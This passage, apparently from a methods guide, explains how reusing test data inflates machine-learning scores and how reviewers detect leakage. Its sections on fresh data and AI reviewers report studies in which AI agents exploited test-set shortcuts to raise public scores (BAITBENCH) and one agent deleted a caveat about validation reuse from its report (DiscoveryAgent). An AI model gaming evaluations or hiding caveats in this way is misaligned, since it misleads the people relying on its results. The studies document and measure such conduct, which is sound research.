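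### New test sets for old benchmarks

Real developers don't submit random graders, so the worst case doesn't show how much harm ordinary reuse does. The first good evidence came from image classification. By 2019, researchers had worked for almost ten years on two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), and had often tuned their models on the same images they used to report accuracy.

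In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 (2,000 images) and ImageNet (10,000 images) by repeating the original procedures, with the same image sources and labelling instructions. They then used both the old and the new test sets to evaluate published models from a decade of research.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the best ImageNet model from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error could account for only a point or two of the drop. The rest had to come either from tuning on the old test images or from the new images being harder.

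To tell these apart, Recht and colleagues compared the drop across models. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set, so their accuracy should have dropped more if adaptation was the cause, but it dropped less. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the new images was roughly 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7 points, so a lead of 5 points on the old test set became a lead of about 8.5 on the new one. The slope for ImageNet was 1.11. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

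The new images were probably harder. For ImageNet, the team had asked paid workers which candidate images showed a given class, and it could choose how many had to agree. Three test sets drawn from the same pool of correctly labelled images under different agreement rules gave average accuracies that differed by 14 points. On the images that most workers had picked, the models scored about 2 points higher than on the original set.

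The study cannot rule out every form of overfitting. If tuning had inflated all the models' scores by about the same amount, the ranking and the slope would be the same. Recht and colleagues point out that testing for this would require new images from exactly the original population, which they did not obtain even though they tried to copy the original procedure.

### Kaggle's public and private scores

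Competitions on the website Kaggle avoid that difficulty. Kaggle usually splits a competition's test cases at random into a public and a private part. Competitors submit predictions for all the cases but see only the public score until the end, when the private score decides the winner. The private part therefore gives a nearly clean measurement on the same population.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 competitions that used accuracy, the average public score was within 2 percentage points of the average private score, in either direction. Five had larger gaps. One of these had a non-random split, another had about 4,000 test cases from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private part of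 90 to 209 cases.

Averages over all submissions could hide overfitting by the leaders, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10% in each competition. They found no clear gap among these top submissions in two of the four largest accuracy competitions, which had up to 35,000 submissions. Public scores were about a point too high in the third and about a point too low in the fourth. A stricter statistical test found more large gaps than chance should produce, especially among top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that it was too small to matter, and suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

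Kaggle competitors know that a private score will decide the result, so they have a reason not to optimize for the public score. Researchers who publish results on an open benchmark don't have that reason, so the finding may not apply to them. It is also weak evidence about test sets of a few hundred cases, where the outliers occurred.

### Why similar models limit the harm

Mania and colleagues proposed that the effects are small because the models make mostly the same mistakes, so their scores are strongly correlated. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that the two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. By the earlier formula for correlated scores, this would cut the winner's excess by more than a third.

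They also calculated how many models somebody could test on ImageNet's 50,000 images while keeping every score within 1 percentage point of the model's true accuracy, with 95% probability. For models that are 75.6% accurate, the ordinary calculation allows about 257,000. Taking the models' similarity into account allows four times as many.

Both figures assume a fixed list of models. If developers use earlier test results to choose new models, the guarantee would require all the models they might have built to be similar, which nobody can measure. Mania and colleagues found indirect evidence of similarity in an automated search on CIFAR-10 that used earlier results to choose new designs. The 20 highest-scoring models from the search agreed on 97.6% of images, compared with about 94% if their mistakes were independent. The researchers leave open whether models for other tasks are as similar.

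Another explanation is that reusing a test set causes less bias when a question has many possible answers. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a study of AI agents that do machine-learning research, mentions work showing this. The grader has only two possible answers, so this does not reduce its bias.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, directly measured how much tuning on the test set inflates scores. They used eight models for each of five image, signal and language datasets. For each model they trained 30 random settings, then compared the test score of the setting that scored best on separate validation data with that of the setting that scored best on the test set. They repeated this 30 times with new splits, training 36,000 models in total. The average inflation was 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 to 2.8 points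 on a language task with only 2,767 examples in total.

When the researchers tuned every model on the test set, the ranking barely changed. Over the five datasets, two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places, and both pairs were nearly tied. When they tuned one model on the test set and its rivals on validation data, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival. Test-tuned scores may therefore be good enough to compare with each other, but not with scores from models tuned on validation data.

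The experiment does not cover adaptive choice, because all 30 settings were drawn before any were scored. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that search methods that learn from earlier results, including tuning by hand, could produce larger gaps.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called Arena, has no fixed test set. Visitors ask their own questions and vote on the answers, and the site turns the votes into a score for each language model. Repeated testing can still inflate a score if a company submits several variants and publishes only the best.

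In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined records of about 2 million votes and found that some companies did test many variants privately. By their count, Meta tested 27 between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 in the same period. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

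Their estimates of the benefit vary. In one passage, the best of 20 simulated variants of differing quality scored about 50 points above the average, while another passage gives about 100 points for ten variants. They also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

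LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the researchers had chosen the spread of quality in the simulation arbitrarily, and that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped. It estimated the inflation at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and said this inflation disappears as new votes arrive. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any provider may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for.

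The intervals around the identical copies were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of nearly 11, so a difference of 17 points is ordinary. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 21 points too high on average. LMArena's lower figure is plausible for variants with more votes. Much of the larger gain in the simulation is real, because the variants differ and the company publishes a better one. Using the votes to choose that variant is legitimate calibration, but the published score should not come from the same votes.

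New votes reduce the inflation only gradually. If a winner's score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, adding 2,000 new votes still leaves it about 7 points too high. LMArena promised to label such a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in, if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, applies a similar label, "preliminary", to any model first tested anonymously, until it has enough new votes. Providers can still test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score permanently and to limit each provider to, for example, three private variants at a time.

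Collecting new votes does not correct for a model tuned to please the site's voters in general, because the new voters have the same tastes. In April 2025, Arena said that the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard had been customized "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on conversations from the site. When these made up 70% of the training data instead of none, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions graded by a language model, so the result does not show what would happen with human votes.

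### The Ladder

A leaderboard can limit overfitting by giving less feedback. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed an algorithm for competitions that publishes a score only when it is clearly a new record:

1. The organizer chooses a margin, such as 1 point.
2. A team submits a system, and the organizer scores it on the hidden test cases.
3. If the score beats the team's best published score by more than the margin, the organizer publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
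4. Otherwise, the organizer shows the old best score again and reveals nothing else.

This defeats the majority vote of random graders. A developer who submits 100 of them sees the published score rise a few times and learns nothing about the rest, so the developer cannot tell which graders to reverse. With a margin of 1 point, the published score can change at most 100 times, however many systems the team submits. There are then far fewer possible histories than in the branching tree, and the test set size needed for a given accuracy grows with log k, as it does for a fixed list.

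*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), a later analysis of the Ladder, finds that the number of cases the Ladder requires grows with the cube of the desired precision, so halving the error takes about eight times as many cases instead of four. It also finds that this number is proportional to how many accounts a participant holds, because each account gets its own feedback.

Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers who respond only to convincing improvements are unknowingly following the Ladder, which could explain why benchmarks last so long. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, argue that this explanation is weaker when a benchmark reports many criteria, such as a score for each task. A system that sets no overall record may still be the best under some weighting of the tasks, and as a result many more submissions produce feedback.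 They prove that, in the worst case, the number of test cases needed grows only with log k if the number of criteria is fixed, but with √k once there are about log k criteria.

They tested this by attacking saved results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. Each submission was a rule that randomly assigned each question to one of two existing models. After up to 32,768 submissions, the program combined the promising rules by majority vote. They ran the attack on one part of each benchmark and checked the result on another.

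| Feedback to the attacker | Average gap between published and held-out scores (points, 90th percentile) | Attacks that ranked first on the reused part but not on the held-out part (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only new records in the overall score | 4.1 | 48.5 |
| Task scores of every system that no earlier one matched or beat on all tasks | 8.4 | 95.2 |

These attacks faced no required margin of improvement, which is an essential part of the Ladder. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, one of the benchmarks, the share of false winners fell from 56.0% to 8.4% with overall scores, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% with task scores. Deliberate attacks show what is possible, but the researchers leave open how often ordinary development produces similar results.

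### The reusable holdout

The Ladder protects a ranking. A researcher who wants to check many separate findings needs answers about each, and Dwork and colleagues developed an algorithm for this, called Thresholdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The researcher can study the calibration data freely but can reach the test set only through the program's replies:

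1. The researcher sets a threshold, an amount of random noise and a budget.
2. For each question, such as the accuracy of a new prompt, the program computes the answer on both datasets.
3. If the two answers differ by less than the threshold, with a little noise added to the comparison, the program returns the answer from the calibration data.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the test-set answer with noise added and reduces the budget by one.
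5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. A prompt that scores 85% on the calibration answers and 83% on the test answers gets the reply 85%, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. A prompt that scores 90% and 82% gets a reply near 82%, and the researcher learns that the prompt has overfitted. Only the second kind of reply uses up the budget, so a careful researcher can ask far more questions than if every reply did.

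The guarantee comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any single case can affect what a program reveals. With a budget B, noise σ and n test cases, replacing one test case can change the probability of any sequence of replies by a factor of at most e^(2B/(σn)). For a budget of 10 and noise of 2 points, the factor is about 1.1 with 10,000 test cases. With the grader's 100 answers, it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is no protection. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) adds that even with plenty of data, the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the test set's size.

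### Hidden labels, submission limits and new cases

Simpler rules are more practical for small test sets. Hiding the labels stops developers from copying answers into a prompt or training on them, but a majority vote of random graders can still inflate accuracy because it needs only the scores. Limiting submissions works better. On 100 answers, a developer with ten random graders reaches 60%, compared with 79% for a developer with 100 graders. Blum and Hardt describe limits on resubmission and the rounding of scores as poorly understood heuristics, however, and a limit also fails if teams share what they learn.

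Only new cases can fix a test set that people have used too often. The grader's developer could have people label 100 answers from each year's students, test on those, and move the previous year's 100 into the calibration data to help improve the next version. The developer should run both the old and the new version on the new answers. If the old version scored 78% last year and the new one scores 81% this year, this year's answers may just be easier, as the ImageNet study showed for images.

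### The FDA's rules on reusing test data

Medical images with reliable labels are expensive, and companies that update their software often want to test each version on the same patients. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) addresses this in nonbinding guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities, such as lung nodules, for a doctor to examine.

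The agency discourages repeated use of test data and encourages companies to collect new, independent cases. A company that wants to reuse cases should show that this does not introduce "unreasonable bias", and the FDA recommends these controls:

- The company draws test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time.
- It removes cases from outdated equipment or imaging methods.
- It sets a small, fixed limit on how often it can use each case. The guidance gives no number.
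- It keeps the data behind a "firewall", so that developers see only summary results.
- It logs every access, with the person, the test conditions and the result.

The log should also let the agency see results that the company never reported, which would reveal the abandoned versions that usually go uncounted.

A company that reuses cases should report performance separately for the reused cases and the new ones. A higher score on the reused cases suggests that the software has become tuned to them. The FDA acknowledges that the separate figures will be less precise. With 200 reused and 100 new cases and a true sensitivity of 80%, the difference between the two scores has a 95% margin of error of about ±10 points, so the comparison would reveal only heavy tuning. A company with a few hundred cases therefore has to rely mainly on the firewall and the limit on reuse.

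## Finding overlap in a paper or in code

The FDA can ask a company for its log of every access to the test data. Most reviewers have only a paper, and sometimes the code and data behind it. In order of increasing effort, they can read the text for signs of overlap, question the authors, read the code, search for cases that appear in both the calibration and validation sets, rerun the analysis with shuffled labels, and test the system on new cases.

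### How often reviewers have found leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews of errors in machine-learning papers from 17 fields. Every review reported leakage, and together they named 294 affected papers. By May 2024, their online list had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields and 648 affected papers.

Twenty of the 41 reviews also state how many papers the reviewers read. In those, 560 of 1,014 papers (55%) had errors. The share was 15% in a neuroimaging review (18 of 122), 78% in a radiology review (39 of 50) and 91% in a law review (156 of 171). These figures do not show how common leakage is across science, because people tend to review a field when they already suspect trouble there. The list also includes kinds of leakage other than overlap. However, Kapoor and Narayanan regard their total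 as a lower bound, because most of the reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

They divide three broad kinds of leakage into eight types. The last column of the table is a rough guide to where a reviewer would notice each type.

| Type of leakage | Example | Where it usually shows |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | Accuracy measured on the training data | Text |
| Preprocessing training and test data together | Oversampling rare cases before the split | Code |
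| Selecting features on training and test data together | Choosing genes using all patients | Code, sometimes text |
| Duplicates | The same image in both sets | Data |
| Illegitimate features | Predicting high blood pressure from the drugs that treat it | Text |
| Test cases older than training cases | Training on 2024 and testing on 2023 | Text or code |
| Related cases in both sets | Different scans of one patient | Data, sometimes text |
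| Unrepresentative test set | Leaving out borderline cases of autism | Text |

The list has no separate entry for testing many versions on one test set, which a reader can rarely see in a finished paper.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reran the analyses in one field, the prediction of civil wars. They started with 124 papers and kept the 12 that predicted civil war, tested on held-out data, and shared complete code and data. They found errors in four, all published in leading political science journals. These were the only four of the 12 that claimed a large advantage for complex machine-learning models over logistic regression, a much older method. One paper filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Two wrongly reused a dataset with values already filled in. The fourth used some features that were proxies for the outcome.

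With the errors corrected, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Filling in missing values with the test rows included made almost no difference in Sharma's experiments, but a reviewer cannot assume that the same mistake is harmless in another study. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, nobody could have caught any of these errors by reading the papers.

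### Signs in the text

Reading still catches the cruder errors within minutes. A reviewer can begin with the sample sizes. If a paper describes 200 labelled answers and reports accuracy on 200 answers, the researchers tested the system on all their labelled data. That is acceptable if they used cross-validation or had fixed the system before they saw the answers, and the paper should say which.

Arithmetic can sometimes expose a mislabelled test set. Suppose a paper reports 84.5% accuracy on a test set of 40 answers. No single run can produce that figure, because 33 correct answers give 82.5% and 34 give 85%. On 200 answers, 169 correct give exactly 84.5%. The reported figure may be an average of several runs, but a reviewer has good reason to ask about the discrepancy.

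A threshold with no stated source is another sign of overlap. If a paper gives a cut-off of 0.37 with no citation and no mention of development data, the cut-off was probably chosen on the same patients used to measure sensitivity. If a paper reports the best of several settings and names no other data for the final test, the score includes selection bias. Depending on the field, "validation accuracy" may also mean the score on the data used to choose the settings.

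Some scores are suspiciously high given the quality of the labels. Suppose two people mark the same answers independently and agree on 90% of them. If both make errors at random and at the same rate e, then (1 − e)² + e² = 0.9, so e is about 5.3%. A grader that was always right would then match one marker's labels on only about 94.7% of the answers. A reported 97% on 1,000 answers would be about three standard errors above that limit. On 100 answers, the gap would be only about one standard error, which could easily be chance. A system can also exceed the limit legitimately if it has learned a habit the markers share, such as accepting a common wrong answer. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend extra scepticism towards any result above a known limit on how predictable something is.

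The drone-gesture study shows several signs of overlap. Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, describes a dataset of 8,869 samples of ten gestures, recorded from six people. The researchers split it 90/10 and reported 99.47% training accuracy and 99.09% test accuracy. With roughly 1,500 samples per person, all six people were certain to appear on both sides if the researchers split by sample. The training and test accuracy curves were nearly identical throughout training, and the model confused almost no gestures with each other. Varga treats these patterns as warnings, not proof, because an easy task with plenty of data would produce them too. The small number of people is stronger evidence here than the curves.

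### Questions for the authors

"Did you keep the test set separate?" is a poor question. Researchers who select features before the split usually believe that they did. Questions that ask for a number, a date or an order of events are harder to answer wrongly by accident, and a reviewer can later compare the answers with the code:

1. How many labelled cases were in each set, and did you split by case, person, document or site?
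2. Which steps did you carry out before the split?
3. How many versions did you score on the test cases, including the ones you abandoned?
4. On which cases did you choose the threshold?
5. Who could see the test labels or the test scores, and from what date?
6. Which cases did you exclude, and had you already seen the system's results on them?

Authors often cannot answer the third question exactly, but a guess is enough for a rough calculation. If they think they tried about 50 versions of a grader on the same 200 answers, and each version is really 80% accurate, the best score could be up to about 6.4 points too high on average.

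Kapoor and Narayanan propose a fixed form with 21 such questions. They applied it to the four faulty civil-war papers and concluded that it would have exposed the error in each. They also warn that wrong answers may falsely reassure a reviewer, and that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

### Reading the code

The code is often missing or impossible to run. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examines 188 projects in which AI research agents had written the code, the results and a report. Of these, 92 had too little evidence to check the report against the work, mostly because a dataset or a trained model was unavailable. A reviewer should count such a project as unverified, not as wrong.

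When the code is available, a reviewer can learn most from the lines that split the data, train a model, and compute a score on the test data. Any computation over several rows before the split may have used test cases. The training lines should receive only training data. If the code scores several models on the test data and keeps the best one, the test set has become calibration data. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) includes a short example program with all three mistakes. It selects features before the split, trains one of two models on the full dataset `X` instead of `X_train`, and keeps whichever model scores higher on the only test set.

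Yang and colleagues automated this kind of reading with static analysis, which examines code without running it. Their tool follows each dataset from where it is loaded to the functions that train and score models. It distinguishes operations that process each row separately from operations that combine rows. It reports a problem if the training data contain test rows or information computed by combining them. It cannot determine which data a programmer meant to use as a test set, so it treats data used for scoring more than once as validation data. It reports repeated testing if no model in the program is scored on data used only once.

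They ran the tool on 107,603 public notebooks (documents that mix code with its results) from projects created on GitHub in September 2021. The table gives the percentage of notebooks with each problem.

| Notebooks | Number | Preprocessed together | Test rows used in training | Test data reused across evaluations | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 107,603 | 12.3 | 6.5 | 18.5 | 29.6 |
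| In projects with 10 or more stars | 920 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 15.9 | 20.9 |
| Tutorials | 1,157 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 11.3 | 16.2 |
| Course assignments | 7,576 | 13.9 | 7.4 | 22.0 | 33.0 |

Even among tutorials, which other people copy, about one in six had a problem. To measure the tool's errors, one researcher labelled 100 random notebooks by hand. A second researcher helped review the cases where the hand labels and the tool disagreed, and they corrected the hand labels for seven notebooks, so experts miss these errors too. In the 94 notebooks the tool could process, it reported 41 problems, of which 40 were real (97.6% precision), and missed 19 of the 59 real ones (67.8% recall). A warning is therefore nearly always worth following up, but a clean result is weak evidence that a notebook has no problems.

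The percentages in the table are probably too low for the same reason. The researchers found at least one problem in 40 of the 100 notebooks they checked by hand, and repeated testing in 32. The tool also cannot detect a test set reused across several notebooks or earlier versions, or one person's records on both sides of a split. It can also flag a problem that doesn't exist if the programmer kept independent test data somewhere else. Public notebooks include homework and hobby projects, so the figures are weak evidence about published research.

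Later tools mainly make the analysis easier to use. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds it into a popular code editor, but relies on the 2022 accuracy figures without measuring accuracy again. It can repair some mistakes automatically, for example by replacing `X` with `X_train`. For a reused test set, it only inserts a line that loads new test data, which the developer has to find. *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* instead compares models trained on labelled examples of faulty code with prompts to a GPT model.

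### Searching for shared and copied cases

Code that splits the data correctly can still produce overlap if the dataset contains the same case twice. A reviewer who has the data can first compare identifiers, such as patient numbers, between the calibration data and the test set, then find the most similar calibration case for each test case and read the closest pairs. Exact text matching is not enough because it misses paraphrased copies.

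The reviewer can then score the system separately on test cases with and without a close match. Suppose the grader marks 83 of 100 test answers correctly, and 30 of the 100 have a near-copy in the calibration data. If it is right on 29 of those 30 and on 54 of the other 70, its accuracy is 97% on answers with a near-copy and 77% on the rest. The difference could also mean that answers that many students word the same way are easier to mark. To help separate the two explanations, the reviewer can give each test case the label of the most similar calibration case. If this simple lookup does almost as well as the system, the test mostly measures memory.

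### Rerunning with shuffled labels

If the labels contain no information, a sound evaluation should find none. A reviewer with the data and runnable code can therefore destroy the connection between inputs and labels and see what accuracy the authors' procedure reports:

1. Shuffle the labels, so that each case keeps its inputs but gets the label of a random case.
2. Run the whole procedure on the shuffled data, including feature selection, tuning and the choice of which figure to report.
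3. Write down the accuracy that the authors would have published.
4. Repeat with at least 20 different shuffles and compare the average with the accuracy of guessing.

Suppose half of the grader's 200 answers were right and half were wrong. On shuffled labels, every setting is then 50% accurate on average, and each score has a standard error of √(0.25/200), or 3.5 points. If the scores of the 20 settings are independent, the best one is on average 1.87 standard errors above 50%. A developer who reports the best score on all 200 answers therefore gets an average of 50 + 3.5 × 1.87, or about 56.6%. A developer who chooses the setting on 100 answers and tests it on the other 100 gets 50% on average, so the 6.6 extra points come entirely from choosing and testing on the same answers.

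One shuffle is not enough to tell the clean procedure from the one with overlap. The clean procedure's score on 100 answers has a standard error of 5 points, so it would exceed 56.6% by chance in about one run in eleven. Averaged over 20 shuffles, its standard error is about 1.1 points. Repeating the shuffle for the grader takes little extra compute, because the developer can store the grader's marks under each setting and score them against each new set of shuffled labels.

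Similar settings give a smaller excess, as they do with real labels. If any two settings mark 16% of the answers differently, the best of 20 averages about 53.7% on shuffled labels. That 3.7-point excess equals the one calculated earlier for equally good 80% graders with the same amount of disagreement. The shuffled run therefore directly estimates the worst-case selection bias, without a guess about how strongly the scores are correlated.

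Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, applied the check to the colon cancer data that Ambroise and McLachlan had used and to prostate cancer data. They tried 124 variants of ten common classification methods, each with five-fold cross-validation, and kept the lowest error. They then repeated this for 20 shuffles of the labels.

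| Data | Best error, real labels | Best error, shuffled labels (median) | Typical error of all variants, shuffled labels (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer, 62 samples | 11% | 31% | 43% |
| Prostate cancer, 102 samples | about 6% | 41% | 52% |

A researcher could thus have reported 69% accuracy on the colon data with meaningless labels. Most of the bias came from choosing among the ten methods, and tuning each method added only moderately. Boulesteix and Strobl suggest publishing the error with meaningless labels alongside the error with the real ones, as in a reduction "from 31% to 11%". The comparison gives good evidence that the genes carry information about the cancer. But 11% is the lowest of 124 error rates, so it is still too optimistic as an estimate of the error on new patients.

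The right baseline depends on the proportions of labels and predictions, so it is not always 50%. In the colon data, 40 of the 62 samples were tumours, so calling every sample a tumour would give an error of 35%. If 80% of the answers being graded are right, a grader setting that marks 80% of them as right will agree with shuffled labels on 68%, on average.

Scores below chance can also occur without any mistake in the code. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, found AUC values below 0.3 on random data with ten-fold cross-validation. Leaving out a fold can bias the classifier towards the wrong class, as probably happened in Varma and Simon's nested cross-validation. Pooling the predictions from all folds to compute one AUC makes this worse, so Parker and colleagues recommend computing an AUC for each fold and averaging them. A reviewer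 should correct this downward bias first, because it could hide an upward bias from overlap.

The check misses some errors. Shuffling can give two copies of a case different labels, so a model that has memorized one copy gains no advantage on the other. The same happens with several scans of one patient. To catch those errors, the reviewer should shuffle diagnoses between patients, so that all scans of a patient keep the same label. A model that recognizes patients from the training set will then score above chance. Shuffling also hides illegitimate features, because it destroys their connection with the outcome. The check can't repeat a developer's own decisions with shuffled labels, so it also misses rules that the developer wrote into a prompt after reading the real ones.

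### Testing on fresh data

Fresh cases can reveal overlap of any kind, including kinds that the reviewer has not thought of. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, show how large the drop can be. They gave seven AI agents small machine-learning projects and told them to get the best score on a public test set. Every project contained a shortcut that would raise this score and fail on a second, hidden test set:

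- In one, the same users or devices appeared in the training data and the public test set, so an agent could look up a user's usual result.
- In another, the public test cases had near-copies with identical answers in the training data.
- In the third, the labels were coin flips, and the only way to beat 50% consistently was to fit the public labels.

Two language models then judged each run from its records and found that the agent had exploited the shortcut in 57.1% of cases. The agent exploited the shared-user shortcut most often, at 82.5%, and the coin flips least often, at 16.3%. Adding a warning about such shortcuts to the instructions lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, so reviewers of AI agents' work should not rely on such a warning.

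In the coin-flip project, accuracy fell by a median of 25 points from the public to the hidden test set in runs with the shortcut, and by 0.5 points in the others. In the two projects where agents predicted a number, the typical error rose by 1.005 in runs with the shortcut and by 0.012 in the others. The hidden score was at least slightly worse in about 70% of the runs without the shortcut too, so the size of the drop is more informative than its direction. The difference between the two groups is partly built in, because the judges saw the hidden scores before deciding which runs had the shortcut, so Prasad and colleagues present it as a check on the consistency of their labels.

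Overlap from choosing among a few settings causes much smaller drops, which are easy to miss with fresh data. If a grader scored 85% on its original 200 answers and its true accuracy is 80%, a reviewer with 100 fresh answers can measure the 5-point drop only to within about ±10 points. The shuffled-label check is much more sensitive to this kind of overlap. Even a large drop may not come from overlap, since the new cases may be harder, as the new ImageNet photographs probably were.

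### Language models as reviewers

Reviewers would like to delegate the early checks to language models, which can read a paper or a program in minutes. Varga tried this by giving six models from different companies the PDF of the drone-gesture paper and the same instruction. All six concluded that the training and test sets were not independent, mainly because only six people had taken part.

The models' unanimous answer is weaker evidence than it seems. The prompt asked whether the procedure was free from data leakage and told the models to examine the evaluation, the curves and the confusion matrix. The test also included only one paper, which had the flaw, so a model that reports leakage in every paper would have done equally well.

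False alarms are a serious problem. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that language models flagged about 69% of correct scientific programs as defective. After the researchers reworded the task, that fell to 36.0%, but the share of defective programs the models caught also fell, from about 88% to 72.8%. If 40 programs in 100 were defective, the models would flag 29 of them under the reworded task, along with 22 correct ones, so more than four warnings in ten would be false. The benchmark contains some mistakes, so some of the programs labelled defective may be correct. Yang and colleagues' tool almost never raises a false alarm, but it looks for only three patterns.

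Language models had similar trouble in older experiments with whole papers. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) tested models on 245 papers that had been withdrawn by their authors because of a known error. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found that error in about half of the papers when allowed up to five suggestions per paper. Only 30% of o3's suggestions were judged to be real problems, a standard that required two other language-model judgements to agree. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) inserted 713 errors into conference papers, and each error undermined a main claim. GPT 5 located 39.1% of them within ten guesses and 19.2% within three. Few of the withdrawn papers were about machine learning, and all of these models are from 2025.

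Newer models do better on a narrower task. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment plans from well-regarded machine-learning papers and made a second version of each with one added flaw, usually by changing about 2% of the text. A model got credit only if it picked the sounder plan with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, succeeded on 78% to 79% of 1,858 pairs.

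A reviewer normally sees one plan, without a sound version to compare it with. When the models scored each plan separately, the best one, Opus 5, gave the sound plan the higher score in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Some errors were reasonable, because human experts judged only about 86% of the pairs to have a real and important flaw. Ebadian and colleagues had also removed pairs that were easy for the models. Only 2.8% of the flaws (about 50 pairs) were data leakage, so the overall figures may not hold for overlap.

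Models sometimes favored a plan for being open about its flaws, which matters for overlap in particular. In one case, a model noticed that a plan leaked information and still preferred it because the plan disclosed the leak. Accuracy improved when the researchers told the models that one plan was flawed, and improved further when they named the type of flaw. This probably explains part of Varga's result, and it suggests that asking a model specific questions like the six above works better than asking for a general review.

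People and models also catch different errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature journals, describes a program that predicts links in a network. An AI reviewer suspected leakage after reading the paper about this program, and the code confirmed it. The program added its own predictions for the test links to the network and then tested itself on the same links. The human expert who checked this also found an error that the AI reviewer had missed, which was that the program chose its best model by test score although it had a validation set.

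A paper may also omit a problem that its authors or their software noted earlier. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an AI coding agent that wrote a research report but removed a warning that the same validation set had been used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three AI auditors missed the removal. A reviewer with access to the working notes should therefore search them for caveats missing from the final text.

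## Repairing and reporting a result that had overlap

An author who learns that calibration and test data overlapped has four options. From strongest to weakest, they are to label new cases and test on them once, rerun the whole procedure with nested resampling, estimate the optimism and subtract it, or disclose the overlap and withdraw the accuracy claim. The choice depends mainly on whether new cases are available and whether a program can repeat every step that the data influenced.

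Suppose the grader's developer has published an accuracy of 85.3% (512 correct marks out of 600). The developer used 200 answers to choose the best of 20 settings, and the published figure is that setting's average over three runs on the same answers. As before, every setting has a true accuracy of 80%, but the developer doesn't know that.

| Repair | New figure for the grader | When it is enough |
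|---|---|---|
| Test once on 400 new answers | 79.0%, with an interval from 75% to 83% | For any claim about the population that the new answers come from |
| Nested resampling of the 200 answers | About 80% on average | When a program made every choice and the new cases will resemble the old ones |
| Subtract the estimated optimism | Between 80.0% and 81.6% | For rough internal decisions, or for an old result that nobody can rerun |
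| Disclose and withdraw | None | When the other three are impossible and the paper has something to offer without the figure |

### Testing on new answers

The developer keeps the published setting unchanged, has people mark 400 new answers, and runs the grader on them once. If it marks 316 correctly, the new accuracy is 79.0%, with a 95% interval of ±4 points. The 400 answers should come from 400 different students. If 80 students contributed five answers each, with the same correlation as before, the interval would be about ±6 points.

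A smaller test would also be valid, but less informative. With 100 answers, the interval would rule out the old 85.3% only about one time in four, compared with about three times in four with 400. Even if the grader had scored 84% on the new answers, too close to 85.3% to rule it out, the 84% should still replace the old figure, because only the 84% would come from answers that had no influence on the grader.

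The 6.3-point drop combines the effect of overlap with chance. Choosing the highest-scoring of 20 equally good settings with independent scores adds 5.3 points on average, and chance in the two samples accounts for the rest here. In a real case, part of the drop might also come from the new answers being harder than the old ones.

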